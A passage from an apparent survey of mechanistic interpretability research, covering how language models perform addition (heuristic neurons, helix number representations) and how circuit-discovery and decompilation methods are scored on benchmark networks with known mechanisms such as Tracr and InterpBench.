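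They fixed everything outside this circuit at its average output and measured the score of the correct answer. The circuit recovered 96% of the gap in that score between a model with every part fixed and the intact model. The circuit still contained every MLP layer, but they then found that about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, roughly 1.5%, were enough.

Many of these neurons respond to recognisable patterns. One is most active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond when a number leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5, or when the answer has a 6 in the tens place. Each neuron also raises the logits of many wrong answers, but several neurons together raise the logit of the correct answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

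The researchers matched neurons to rules automatically. For example, a neuron counted as following a rule that covers 1,000 prompts if the rule covered at least 600 of the 1,000 prompts that activated the neuron most. By this test, 91% of the important neurons followed at least one rule. Disabling all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy, which started at 95%, by an average of 29 percentage points on the prompts the rule covers and by less on other prompts. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 neurons per layer whose rules applied to a given prompt brought accuracy close to zero.

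The account explains the model's mistakes less well. Nikankin and colleagues suspected that the model fails when too few rules cover a prompt, but the prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons than those it got right. The neurons' total support for the correct answer was only slightly lower on the failed prompts.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, mostly in GPT-J, and found that the vector for a number $a$ is approximately a weighted combination of nine quantities: $a$ itself, and

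$$\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\qquad\text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

A point that goes round a circle while moving along a line traces a helix. Here four circles share one line. Adding 36 and 59 by adding their angles gives:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | Answers that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd numbers |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiples of 5 |
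| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Numbers ending in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 and 195 |

The line separates 95 from 195, and the shorter circles separate neighbouring answers, as extra frequencies do in modular addition. The numbers 94 and 96 are 3.6° from 95 on the circle of period 100, but 36° from it on the circle of period 10.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by changing the first number in a sum, then replacing the new number's vector with one calculated from the helix for the original number. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the original number's real vector and 6.13 for that vector reduced to nine principal components. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no comparable effect.

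They describe the rest of the computation in three stages. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 use these helices to build a helix for $a+b$, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn this helix into logits. About 1% of GPT-J's neurons were enough to get 80% of the prompts right. When the researchers replaced these neurons' inputs with fitted waves in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, the model kept about 75% of that performance.

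Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. They suspect that the model multiplies sines and cosines, as in the Clock, but acknowledge that it may use the Pizza instead. Their evidence is strong for the step's inputs and outputs but much weaker for the step itself, where the Clock and the Pizza differ. The helix for $a+b$ mattered less in Llama3.1-8B, and they think this model probably uses a modified algorithm.

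### Do the two accounts conflict?

The titles suggest a contradiction, but the two groups did not test the models under the same conditions.

| | Heuristics study | Helix study |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The problem alone | An instruction or introduction, then the problem |
| Numbers | 0 to 300 | 0 to 99 |
| Accuracy of GPT-J on addition | 23% | 80.5% |
| Accuracy of the Llama 8B model on addition | 97% | 98% |

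Both groups traced only the problems a model got right, so the heuristics study's account of GPT-J covers only the minority of additions it got right without an instruction. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found an abrupt change in GPT-J's representation of numbers at 100 and concluded that it seems to store three-digit numbers in a different space, so the model could use one method for 36 + 59 and another for 236 + 59.

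Even on the same prompts, many of the rules could describe waves. Suppose a neuron's input is $\cos(2\pi(s-5)/10)$, where $s$ is the sum. This is 1 when $s$ ends in 5, about 0.81 when it ends in 4 or 6, and lower otherwise. If the neuron is active only when its input is above 0.9, it follows the rule "the answer ends in 5". Nikankin and colleagues would record the rule, and Kantamneni and Tegmark would fit the wave. Similarly, rules about odd numbers or remainders after division by 5 correspond to the circles of period 2 and 5, and rules about ranges could come from the line or the longest wave.

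Some rules are harder to translate. In the heuristics study, Nikankin and colleagues also looked for remainders after division by 3, 7, 11 and 13, and they give an example of a subtraction neuron that responds to multiples of 8. None of the four circles has any of these periods, so such a neuron would have to combine several circles or use other information. They regard waves as only part of a more complex mechanism.

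The groups also looked at partly different components. In GPT-J, Nikankin and colleagues classified neurons from layer 17 onwards because that is the first layer where a simple classifier can read the answer. By Kantamneni and Tegmark's account, the model has almost finished building the helix for the sum by then and is about to convert it into logits. GPT-J could therefore use helices to add and a collection of rules to turn the result into a number.

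Both accounts could be right about GPT-J, and experiments that disable neurons can't distinguish between them. A neuron that reads from the helix is also active on only some sums, so disabling it would do selective damage under either account.

A more informative experiment would change part of the helix and measure the effect on the heuristic neurons. In 36 + 59, we could give the first number the position that 38 has on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10, and leave the longest circle and the line unchanged. If the neurons read from the helix, those for answers ending in 5 should become inactive, those for answers ending in 7 should become active, and the model should answer 97. If the neurons for answers ending in 5 stay active, their information comes from somewhere else.

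The combining step needs another test, because a table of digit pairs gives the same results as adding angles for every whole number. Placing the first number halfway between 6 and 7 on the circle of period 10 might distinguish the two methods. Adding angles would shift the result by half a step, while a table would be more likely to jump from one digit to the next. But ordinary sums never involve half a digit, so a strange answer would be hard to interpret.

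### The method Claude describes

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found what looks like a lookup table in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's 2024 model. They traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the sum by combining "near 36" with "near 60" to get "near 92". Another uses only the last digits, and looks up that 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the model doesn't need to carry.

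When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They also traced the one-word answer in this conversation and found the same features as before. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the model learns to describe arithmetic from text in its training data but learns to do arithmetic by a separate process. Carrying is also the obvious reference program for addition, so the model's statement would seem to confirm the wrong mechanism. However, Claude gave this answer without written working, and a model that writes out each digit might really carry.

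The tracing method described in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) trains more interpretable units, called features, to imitate the model's MLPs, then maps how these features influence each other on one prompt. With the features in place of the MLPs and corrections added for that prompt, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original, but it may use different mechanisms. Researchers therefore have to test the map by intervening on the original model.

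Lindsey and colleagues did this for the last-digit table, using a citation to a journal. Claude has to predict the year of volume 36, and the journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced the "6 and 9" feature with the one for "9 and 9", the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that Claude uses the feature to find last digits, even outside explicit sums. It is weaker evidence about how the rough path works. They also report that the method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are the successes.

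### Neurons that work on circles

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, May 2026) comes closest to reconciling the heuristics with the helix. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They found that the model arranges the months in a circle, but first computes 6 + 8 = 14, as in ordinary addition, and only later converts 14 into February. A person would probably write a program that adds modulo 12 instead.

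They established this with interchange interventions, using rotations to find where the model stores each value. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap in another month or another number of months with over 95% accuracy. After the MLP, accuracy for the input month fell by about 80 points, while swapping the resulting month worked almost every time. They then copied the result of a months question into an unrelated addition problem. When the copied result came from "six months after August", the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. In over 60% of cases, it gave either the predicted sum or exactly 100 more.

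Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, so a model that added modulo 12 would represent both with the same value. But copying the model's representations of the two sums into an addition problem produced different numbers.

Feucht and colleagues also identified 28 neurons in this MLP, about 0.2% of them, that work on months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. The neurons form separate clusters, each of which computes the sum for a wave of one period, such as 2, 5 or 10. So, at least in this layer, a small set of specialised neurons and a set of circles are the same mechanism described at two levels. Kantamneni and Tegmark's evidence for the helix was weakest in this model.

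The researchers had to make these waves ten times stronger than usual to steer the model's answers. They take this as a sign that the waves alone may not fully override later computation. Both the Clock and the Pizza handle one frequency at a time, so the division into periods fits either one and doesn't show which the model uses.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophy paper, describes the circuit as "a truly general and reliable algorithm" and treats it as a reason to trust the model on new examples. That description seems too strong for the whole task. Llama-3.1-8B answered 82% of the months questions correctly when the number of months was 12 or less, and most of its errors came when the answer passed the end of the year. On questions it got wrong, copying the result into an addition problem revealed the correct sum in 63% of interventions. The conversion back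 to months is apparently less reliable than the addition.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested the heuristics in more settings by giving three Llama 3 models the same problems as symbols, Python code and word problems. They found a small set of important neurons common to all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction.

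Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share one circuit. But the neurons are in late layers, where the answer is already forming, so copying their activations may only carry the answer across. The helix account would predict the same recovery. The results also raise a question about the rules, which seem less stable across formats than the neurons, since only 53.9% of the shared addition neurons in Llama-3-8B had exactly the same types of rule in all three formats.

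### Judging an account without the program

When researchers have no program to compare a model with, they usually measure how much of its behaviour an explanation accounts for, and these figures are easy to misread. The 96% for the circuit in the heuristics study shows that the chosen parts are enough to produce the answers, not that the rules describe those parts correctly. The 75% in the helix study does measure how well a description works, because the researchers replaced the neurons' real inputs with waves. We don't know whether the remaining 25% reflects a poor fit, a second mechanism or both.

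Errors can provide a check that doesn't depend on knowing the program. Of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were exactly 10 too low and 27.9% were exactly 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the low answers were no more common when the last digits added up to at least 10, which is evidence against a failure to carry. The helix explains the errors better, because numbers that differ by 10 have the same position on three of its four circles.

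Observations like these can show that a particular model doesn't use a particular program, but they don't show how language models add in general. The 2026 studies still used Llama models from 2024, which treat a number such as 236 as a single token. A model that reads one digit at a time would need some way to combine the digits, and might well carry from one column to the next.

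## Benchmarks with known answers: what a good score shows about trained networks

Researchers know the mechanism of a benchmark network, so they can score a method by how much of that mechanism it recovers. The score describes the method's success on that network, but most people who use the method want to apply it to networks that nobody designed. If they use it to explain how GPT-J or Llama adds numbers, for example, they have no known program to check the explanation against.

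### Scoring a search for circuits

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for the connections, or edges, that a network needs for a task. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each edge, it replaces the value passing along the edge with the value from a different, "corrupted" input. If $G$ is the full network, $H$ the circuit so far and $H'$ the same circuit without the edge, ACDC removes the edge when

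$$D(G,H') - D(G,H) < \tau,$$

where $D$ measures how far the circuit's output is from the network's and $\tau$ is a threshold that the researcher chooses.

"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" tests ACDC on two Tracr networks and on three circuits that researchers had found by hand in language models. One Tracr network computes the share of tokens so far that are "x", and the other reverses a list, so that 0, 3, 2, 1 becomes 1, 2, 3, 0. The paper compares ACDC with Subnetwork Probing (SP), which uses gradient descent to learn which parts to keep, and HISP, which ranks parts by a gradient-based estimate of their importance. The score is the area under a curve (AUC) that plots correctly included edges against wrongly included ones. A perfect method gets 1 and guessing gets about 0.5.

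| Circuit | ACDC | HISP | SP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled: share of "x" | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.525 |
| Compiled: reverse a list | 0.200 | 0.577 | 0.193 |
| Found by hand: complete a sentence with the right name | 0.869 | 0.789 | 0.823 |
| Found by hand: choose a later year | 0.853 | 0.693 | 0.806 |
| Found by hand: complete a Python docstring | 0.982 | 0.805 | 0.937 |

ACDC did worst on the compiled networks, the only ones whose circuits are certain. According to the paper's text, ACDC beat both other methods at reversing lists, but HISP's score is well ahead in this table. ACDC's score of 0.200 isn't clear evidence that it did worse than guessing, because Conmy and colleagues drew the curve pessimistically between the circuits each method returned, which lowers the score when a method returns few circuits.

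When they replaced values with zeros instead, ACDC recovered both compiled circuits perfectly at any threshold above zero. This is probably because unused parts of a Tracr network already output zero, so replacing their output with zero changes nothing. Replacing values with those from a corrupted input, however, can hide parts that the program uses. To reverse a list of four, the program calculates the target positions 3, 2, 1, 0, which are the same for every list of four. If the corrupted input is another list of that length, replacing the positions doesn't affect the answer, so ACDC removes edges that the program needs.

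The high scores on the hand-found circuits are hard to interpret. Researchers found those circuits by replacing activations and observing the effects. ACDC automates that procedure, so its results may match theirs partly because both miss the same things. Conmy and colleagues say that the hand-found circuits are "not 100% reliable" as ground truth and probably include unnecessary edges and omit important ones.

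### More programs

Two compiled networks are too few to compare methods, and writing RASP programs is slow. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) therefore asked language models to write the programs for *TracrBench*. They accepted a program only if it ran without errors, matched a Python version on 1,000 inputs, passed Tracr's validator, and compiled into a network that gave the right outputs on the same inputs.

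In 2024, GPT-4-turbo correctly wrote 57 of 101 test programs in RASP, given 20 example programs in the prompt and up to five attempts per task. Most of the programs it got right were short, and it solved 96% of the same tasks in Python. People wrote the programs that the models got wrong. The finished dataset has 121 programs with their compiled networks, the largest with 2.7 million parameters. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* showed that by 2026, frontier models could write the weights of a game-playing network directly.

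Checking only the outputs is enough to build a dataset like this, because if a model writes an unexpected algorithm that gives the right answers, Tracr compiles that algorithm and it becomes the known mechanism. The same check is not enough when a method has to recover the mechanism from the weights.

### Recovering a program from its weights

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated about 533,000 random RASP programs, compiled them and trained another transformer to turn the weights back into code. They tested this decompiler on 1,000 new programs. In one test, it predicted each piece of code after seeing the correct code up to that point. In the other, it had to continue from its own output, as it would in practice.

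| Share of the decompiler's programs | Continuing the correct code | Continuing its own code |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the source program | About 30% | 26% |
| Same outputs as the source program | 41% | 73% |
| Runs without errors | 60% | 91% |

Thurnherr and Riesen report in their abstract that the decompiler reproduced over 30% of programs exactly and that over 70% were functionally equivalent, but these figures come from different tests. In the realistic test, 26% were identical to the original programs and another 47% had different code but gave the same outputs. They count all 73% as "a valid decompilation".

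Some of the differences are harmless. In one example, the source program takes the absolute value of a count, while the decompiler's program returns the count if it is positive and zero otherwise. A count is never negative, so the two operations always give the same output. Where Tracr compiles such an operation into a lookup table, no one can tell from the weights which version the programmer wrote.

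In other cases, counting equivalent programs as valid means checking only that they compute the same function, not that they use the same algorithm. Tracr's two sorting programs give the same answers on lists without repeats but compile to different networks. If the decompiler were given the longer program's weights and returned the shorter program, it would pass a test on such lists even though it had missed one of the network's variables. The decompiler paper's data suggest that this could happen often. In a sample of 10,000 programs, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 inputs, but only about 5% were duplicates. Thurnherr and Riesen acknowledge that programs with equal outputs may differ internally, yet they use equal outputs as their standard of success.

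The share of programs with the right algorithm is therefore between 26% and 73%. One could narrow this range by compiling each of the decompiler's programs and comparing the new weights with the originals. A match would show that the remaining difference in the code does not affect the weights. Without this test, a system could pass by running the network on many inputs and writing any program that reproduces its outputs, which requires no knowledge of the mechanism.

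The decompiler also has about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it decompiles. Tracr's weights are sparse and those of trained networks are dense, which Thurnherr and Riesen list as an obstacle to using the decompiler in practice.

### Training a network to follow a known circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, tried to combine a known mechanism with realistic weights. They started with a compiled network and trained a slightly larger transformer to respond to interventions in the same way. Before training, they assigned each part of the compiled network to an attention head or MLP layer in the larger one, leaving the extra heads unassigned.

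This builds on interchange intervention training, an earlier method from Geiger, Wu and colleagues that penalises the network whenever its output after an interchange intervention differs from the program's. The earlier method never intervenes on parts of the network that match no variable in the program, so those parts can affect the answer without penalty.

Suppose the program computes $3x + 2$, and the network's output is the sum of three parts. Part P holds $3x + 2$, as intended, but Q holds $x$ and R holds $-x$. The base input is 1 and the source input is 4.

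| Part replaced | Output of the network | Required output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 + 1 − 1 = 5 | 5 |
| P | 14 + 1 − 1 = 14 | 14 |
| Q | 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 | 5 |

The network passes the original test, which only replaces P. Strict interchange intervention training also replaces parts like Q and penalises any change in the answer. Its extra loss is

$$\sum_{b,s}\mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\ \mathrm{IntInv}(M,b,s,V)\big),$$

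where $y_b$ is the correct answer for the base input $b$, and $\mathrm{IntInv}$ is the output of the network $M$ on $b$ after the unaligned part $V$ takes its value from the source input $s$. A third loss penalises wrong answers when nobody intervenes.

InterpBench contains 86 networks trained in this way. Of these, 85 follow circuits from Tracr programs, including 59 from TracrBench. The other follows a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had described in GPT-2 small for completing a sentence with the right name. Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main Tracr-based networks until they scored 100% on both interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) and a strict version of it, which checks that replacing an unaligned part leaves the output unchanged. The 69 networks they added later scored close to 100% on both.

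### How well the circuits hold up

On separate test data, replacing a part outside the circuit almost never changed the answer. The largest effect was 9%, in the network that computes the share of "x". Networks trained without the strict loss often depended heavily on such parts.

Other interventions gave less clear results. Gupta and colleagues replaced all the parts outside the circuit at once with their average outputs. Accuracy then ranged from 63% to 100% on the classification tasks. In the network that computes the share of "x", a number between 0 and 1, no answers were correct to within 0.05, and only 84% were correct to within 0.25. When the researchers used zeros instead of averages, many outside parts had large effects even when replaced individually. In one network, replacing the median outside part changed the answer 75% of the time.

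Gupta and colleagues say that the effects of setting parts to zero may mean the circuits are not entirely correct, but note that researchers generally consider this intervention unreliable. Strict training allows an unaligned part to contribute a constant amount, and the rest of the network may depend on that amount. Training also replaced only one unaligned part at a time, so another part could have compensated for the one replaced. For the later networks, they replaced several unaligned parts together, selecting each with a 50% chance, which makes such backups harder to learn.

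The known mechanism in InterpBench also covers only whole heads and MLP layers. Training determines which value a head must pass on, but not how its attention weights and the vectors it reads produce that value. Researchers therefore have no known answer against which to check an explanation of the inside of a head, so InterpBench is a better test of finding circuits than of explaining every step.

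### Comparing five methods

Gupta and colleagues ran five methods on the 16 main networks: ACDC, two versions of SP (one that selects whole parts and one that selects edges) and two versions of edge attribution patching. Attribution patching estimates the effect of every edge at once from the network's gradients. If $a$ is a value on the ordinary input, $a'$ its value on the other input and $m$ a measure of the answer, it estimates the effect as

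$$(a-a')\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}.$$

The version with integrated gradients averages the slope over several points between the two inputs.

| Method compared with ACDC | p-value | Effect size in favour of ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| SP on whole parts | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| SP on edges | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| Attribution patching | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.099 | 0.555 |

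An effect size of 0.5 means neither method tends to score higher. ACDC was clearly better than SP on whole parts, which earlier tests on a handful of circuits had not established. Its advantage on edges was statistically significant but very small. Gupta and colleagues say integrated gradients is as good as ACDC, but a non-significant difference across 16 networks does not show that the methods are equal.

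The way these networks were trained may have lowered the score of ordinary attribution patching. Their gradients were very small, possibly because training continued until both intervention measures reached 100%. Suppose an answer stays the same as a value falls from 1 to 0.6, then changes abruptly. The slope at 1 is zero, so attribution patching estimates no effect, even though replacing the 1 with a 0 would change the answer. Averaging the slope between 1 and 0 includes the abrupt change. So a low score for attribution patching here may not predict a low score on a network with larger gradients.

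### Realistic weights

Most weights in a Tracr network are zero, while those in an InterpBench network are distributed much as they are after ordinary training. On the task of computing the share of "x", Gupta and colleagues measured how far each network's weight distribution diverged from that of a transformer trained only on the answers. The divergence was 6.87 for the Tracr network and 0.16 for the InterpBench network.

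They also ran ACDC on all three kinds of network, replaced everything it rejected with average values, and measured accuracy at different thresholds. Across five tasks, the accuracy of the strictly trained networks correlated with that of the ordinary ones at 0.80, compared with 0.57 for the Tracr networks. ACDC generally found circuits more easily in the Tracr networks.

This is reasonable evidence that InterpBench is a more realistic test than Tracr, but not that its networks compute like ordinary ones. Shuffling the weights in a matrix would leave their distribution unchanged but destroy the computation. The accuracy results are more informative because they depend on how the parts work together. But on both measures, networks trained without the strict loss were slightly closer to ordinary networks, with a divergence of 0.12 and a correlation of 0.86. Gupta and colleagues consider these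 differences too small to support a substantial claim.

### Known circuits beside pretrained models

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested methods on a known circuit and on pretrained language models. For the known circuit, they used the InterpBench method to train their own small network on the name-completion task. They scored each method by how well it ranked the circuit's edges above the others, with 1 as a perfect score.

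The pretrained models have no known circuit, so Mueller and colleagues measured how closely a circuit's behaviour matched the full model's. If $m$ is the difference between the logits of two possible answers, $N$ the full model, $C$ the circuit and $\varnothing$ the model with every part replaced, the circuit's faithfulness is

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit reproduces the model's preference between the answers. The score is the average distance from 1 over circuits of many sizes, so a perfect method would score 0.

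| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients, on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

On the same task, two methods performed very differently on the known circuit and on trained networks. Exact patching, which replaces each edge and measures the effect directly instead of estimating it, did worse than random choice on the known circuit but had the best score on GPT-2. Information flow routes, which compares vectors for similarity and makes no interventions, found most of the known circuit but was hardly better than random choice on Qwen.

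The full table contains ten methods and variants. Their rankings on the known circuit have a correlation of about 0.65 with their rankings on Qwen and about zero with those on GPT-2. Exact patching accounts for much of the disagreement with GPT-2, and without it the correlation rises to about 0.35. Ten methods are too few for a precise estimate, but a known circuit is an unreliable guide to how methods rank on pretrained models if it predicts the ranking on one and not on another.

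The disagreement may come from differences between the scores as well as between the networks. A method can match a model's behaviour with a different set of edges if the model has redundant routes, so a good score on GPT-2 doesn't show that exact patching found the true circuit. Mueller and colleagues also ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow. Calculating the behavioural score on the known network as well would show how much of the disagreement comes from using different scores.

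MIB also uses IIA to test whether methods can find a single variable in a pretrained model. For two-digit addition, the variable is whether to carry the 1. The best method for Llama-3.1 8B on this task learns a rotation from the interventions. Its IIA averaged 54% across layers and reached 65% at its best layer. On multiple-choice science questions, where the variable is the position of the correct answer, the same method averaged 74%.

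The lower score for addition doesn't show that the method failed, because this part of the benchmark uses a human program as the ground truth for a trained network. Mueller and colleagues present carrying as a hypothesis about the models, but the studies of addition in Llama found waves and heuristics instead. If Llama doesn't carry, a perfect method should fail to find a carry variable, and a method that scored 100% would be suspect.

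*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a later competition on MIB. For circuits, effective strategies included combining several methods and discarding parts whose contributions were unstable. For variables, non-linear methods brought substantial improvements. That result needs caution, because Sutter and colleagues used non-linear maps to get perfect scores from untrained models. MIB's private test data for the name task use new names and objects, which should expose a map that has only memorised the old ones. Running the winning methods on untrained models would show whether the methods add computation that the model lacks.

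### From compiled networks to trained ones

The inference from "this method works on compiled networks" to "this method works on trained ones" needs four premises:

1. The source program correctly describes the compiled network. Compilation guarantees this, although other descriptions may also pass the same interventions.
2. The method was scored on recovering the program's steps, and not just its outputs. The decompiler's 73% does not meet this condition.
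3. Trained networks have the properties that the method relied on to succeed. ACDC's perfect result with zeros probably relied on unused parts that output zero, which trained networks rarely have.
4. The method can represent the kind of mechanism that training produces. A method that looks only for variables with a few separate values could recover many Tracr programs and still miss the circles in a network that adds.

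Compilation supports only the first premise. Good scoring can establish the second, but the others are claims about trained networks, which no number of compiled examples can establish.

A failure on these benchmarks seems easier to interpret than a success. Thurnherr and Scheurer argue that a method able to interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret those compiled by Tracr, so compiled networks are suitable for testing methods but not for developing them. Gupta and colleagues similarly call InterpBench a "worst-case analysis" and say methods that fail on it will not give faithful results on the most advanced language models. Both arguments depend on the benchmark networks being easier to interpret in every respect that matters.

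A method that fails on a benchmark network may still work on an ordinary one. Small gradients can make an InterpBench network harder for attribution patching than an ordinary network, and exact patching did badly on the known circuit but well on GPT-2 by the behavioural measure. A failure does refute the claim that a method works on transformers in general. Whether it also counts against using the method on trained networks depends on why the method failed. ACDC's trouble with reversed lists is a useful warning if it came from corrupted inputs that kept the positions the same, because someone could make that mistake with any network. A failure caused by unusually small gradients would be weaker evidence about other networks.

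The best defence of these benchmarks is that they can refute general claims, reveal specific mistakes and allow calibration. With a known circuit, researchers can count how many edges a method wrongly includes or misses at each threshold, then choose a threshold with a known error rate. They can't do this for GPT-2, because the published circuit is uncertain. Gupta and colleagues found that some heads outside GPT-2's name-completion circuit had larger effects than some inside it. Replacing the first MLP layer, which the circuit doesn't include, changed the answer 99.9% of the time. Researchers still have to check an error rate from a known circuit on the kind of network where they plan to use the method.

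### Where the resemblance fails

Tracr networks differ from trained networks most obviously in having sparse weights and a separate direction for each variable. InterpBench removes much of the sparsity, but each of its networks performs only one task. Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders, which are meant to separate overlapping features, because the InterpBench networks have too few features for a meaningful test.

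Tracr's networks also lack layer normalisation, which most language models use to rescale the residual stream before each layer. Suppose a stream holds two variables with values 3 and 4. Dividing by the vector's length, 5, gives 0.6 and 0.8. If a researcher sets the 4 to zero, the length becomes 3 and the other variable's rescaled value rises from 0.6 to 1, even though the researcher didn't change that variable. In a Tracr network it would stay at 3. A method that treats the effect of each intervention as the effect of one variable could therefore be accurate on Tracr's networks and misleading on a language model.

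The choice of algorithms is a more basic limitation. People or language models wrote the programs in these benchmarks, and they used the kind of algorithms programmers normally use. A programmer would be unlikely to add numbers by averaging points on a circle, or to track swaps by first working out whether the number of swaps is odd or even. Adding more ordinary programs would not fix this. Researchers could instead set the weights of a Clock and a Pizza network by hand and check whether a method can tell them apart. This would test the method on algorithms that training is thought to produce.

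InterpBench doesn't remove this limitation, because its training imposes the human's algorithm. Gradient descent finds the weights, but the losses penalize any other circuit. The resulting networks show what realistic weights can look like when they carry out a given program, but they don't show which program a network would learn if trained only on the correct answers.

Strict training also removes some of what makes circuits hard to find. In InterpBench's name-completion network, replacing the median part of the circuit changed the answer 99% of the time. In GPT-2, the median effect for the published circuit was 1.4%. The networks differ greatly in size, but Gupta and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 may also spread the computation more widely or have more redundancy. A method that looks for parts with large individual effects would find the circuit much more easily in the benchmark. Training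 networks to keep redundant copies of a known circuit would make the test harder, and probably more like finding circuits in a language model.

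## Checking an explanation without a reference program

When researchers have no known circuit to compare an explanation with, they can derive a program from the network's weights, train a network in a restricted form that converts directly into code, or use the explanation to prove how accurate the network is. None of these methods requires guessing the right program beforehand. They differ in how they treat rival explanations that all seem to work.

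### Turning a trained transformer into a program

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) decompile small transformers that they trained in the ordinary way. They first rewrite the whole network as a program, then remove the parts that don't affect its answers.

They write the program in D-RASP, their own dialect of RASP, in which attention computes softmax-weighted averages, as in real transformers. Every program starts with the token and the position at each place in the sequence, and each path that information can take through the network becomes another variable. A one-layer network with one head becomes 13 lines. Four lines compare tokens and positions in every combination, two average the tokens and positions that the head attends to, one applies the MLP, five turn the variables into logits, and the last adds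 up the logits.

This program gives exactly the same outputs as the network if a fixed linear operation can replace layer normalisation. But the program's length grows exponentially with the number of layers. With four heads per layer, the program has 56 lines for a one-layer network and 16,201,616 for a four-layer network.

Huang and colleagues therefore simplify the program in three steps:

1. They prune it by giving each connection a trainable gate. A closed gate replaces whatever passes through it with a learned constant. Training keeps the outputs close to the network's while closing as many gates as possible, and it also fits the linear replacement for layer normalisation. To avoid writing out millions of lines, they prune whole heads and MLP layers first, then paths, then individual comparisons.
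2. They split each MLP into operations with one input each, where this is possible, and try to replace each operation with a simple function from a library. One such function keeps only the largest entry of a vector.
3. They try to replace the matrices that control attention and logits with simple rules, such as "attend to the previous position". If no rule works, they push the matrix's entries towards zero and then towards whole numbers, which makes it easier to read.

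They judge the result by its match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program and the network make the same prediction at every scored position. A decompilation succeeds if match accuracy reaches 90%, and they report the shortest program that meets this threshold. Both networks in the example above, which find the most frequent character in a string, decompiled to equivalent three-line programs.

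### Which networks they could decompile

The networks had between one and four layers. Eleven tasks were algorithmic, including sorting, copying and binary addition. The other 17 used formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule, and the network had to give the symbols that could come next. Huang and colleagues trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens, tested on inputs of up to 150, and required the programs to match at all of these lengths. The table shows the results for the network that generalised best on each task.

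| | Generalised to longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The results support an earlier conjecture that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks with short RASP programs. But the link isn't exact, since for five languages the network generalised but decompilation produced no program. Huang and colleagues also trained ten networks with different random seeds on each of the eight algorithmic tasks. Decompilation succeeded for two networks on a task where none of the ten generalised, and for only seven on another where all ten did.

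Networks that don't generalise are also harder to decompile under this test, because a short program is unlikely to reproduce the erratic answers they may give on long inputs. To check this, Huang and colleagues took six networks that were at least 99.4% accurate at the training lengths but did poorly on much longer inputs, and tried to match them only on inputs of up to 50 tokens. Three could then be decompiled, but the other three still could not, so their mechanisms may be complicated even where they give the right answers.

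### A program for nested brackets

One of the shortest recovered programs handles strings with one kind of bracket, nested at most four deep. With clearer variable names, the whole program is:

```
shares = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
scores = element_wise_op(shares)
logits = project(inp=scores, op=(inp==out))
prediction = sigmoid(logits)
```

The first line sets no condition on attention, so attention averages over all tokens so far and gives the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the beginning-of-sequence token. The second line, the MLP, turns these shares into a score for each possible next symbol. The third passes the scores on unchanged, and the fourth uses each score separately to determine whether that symbol may come next.

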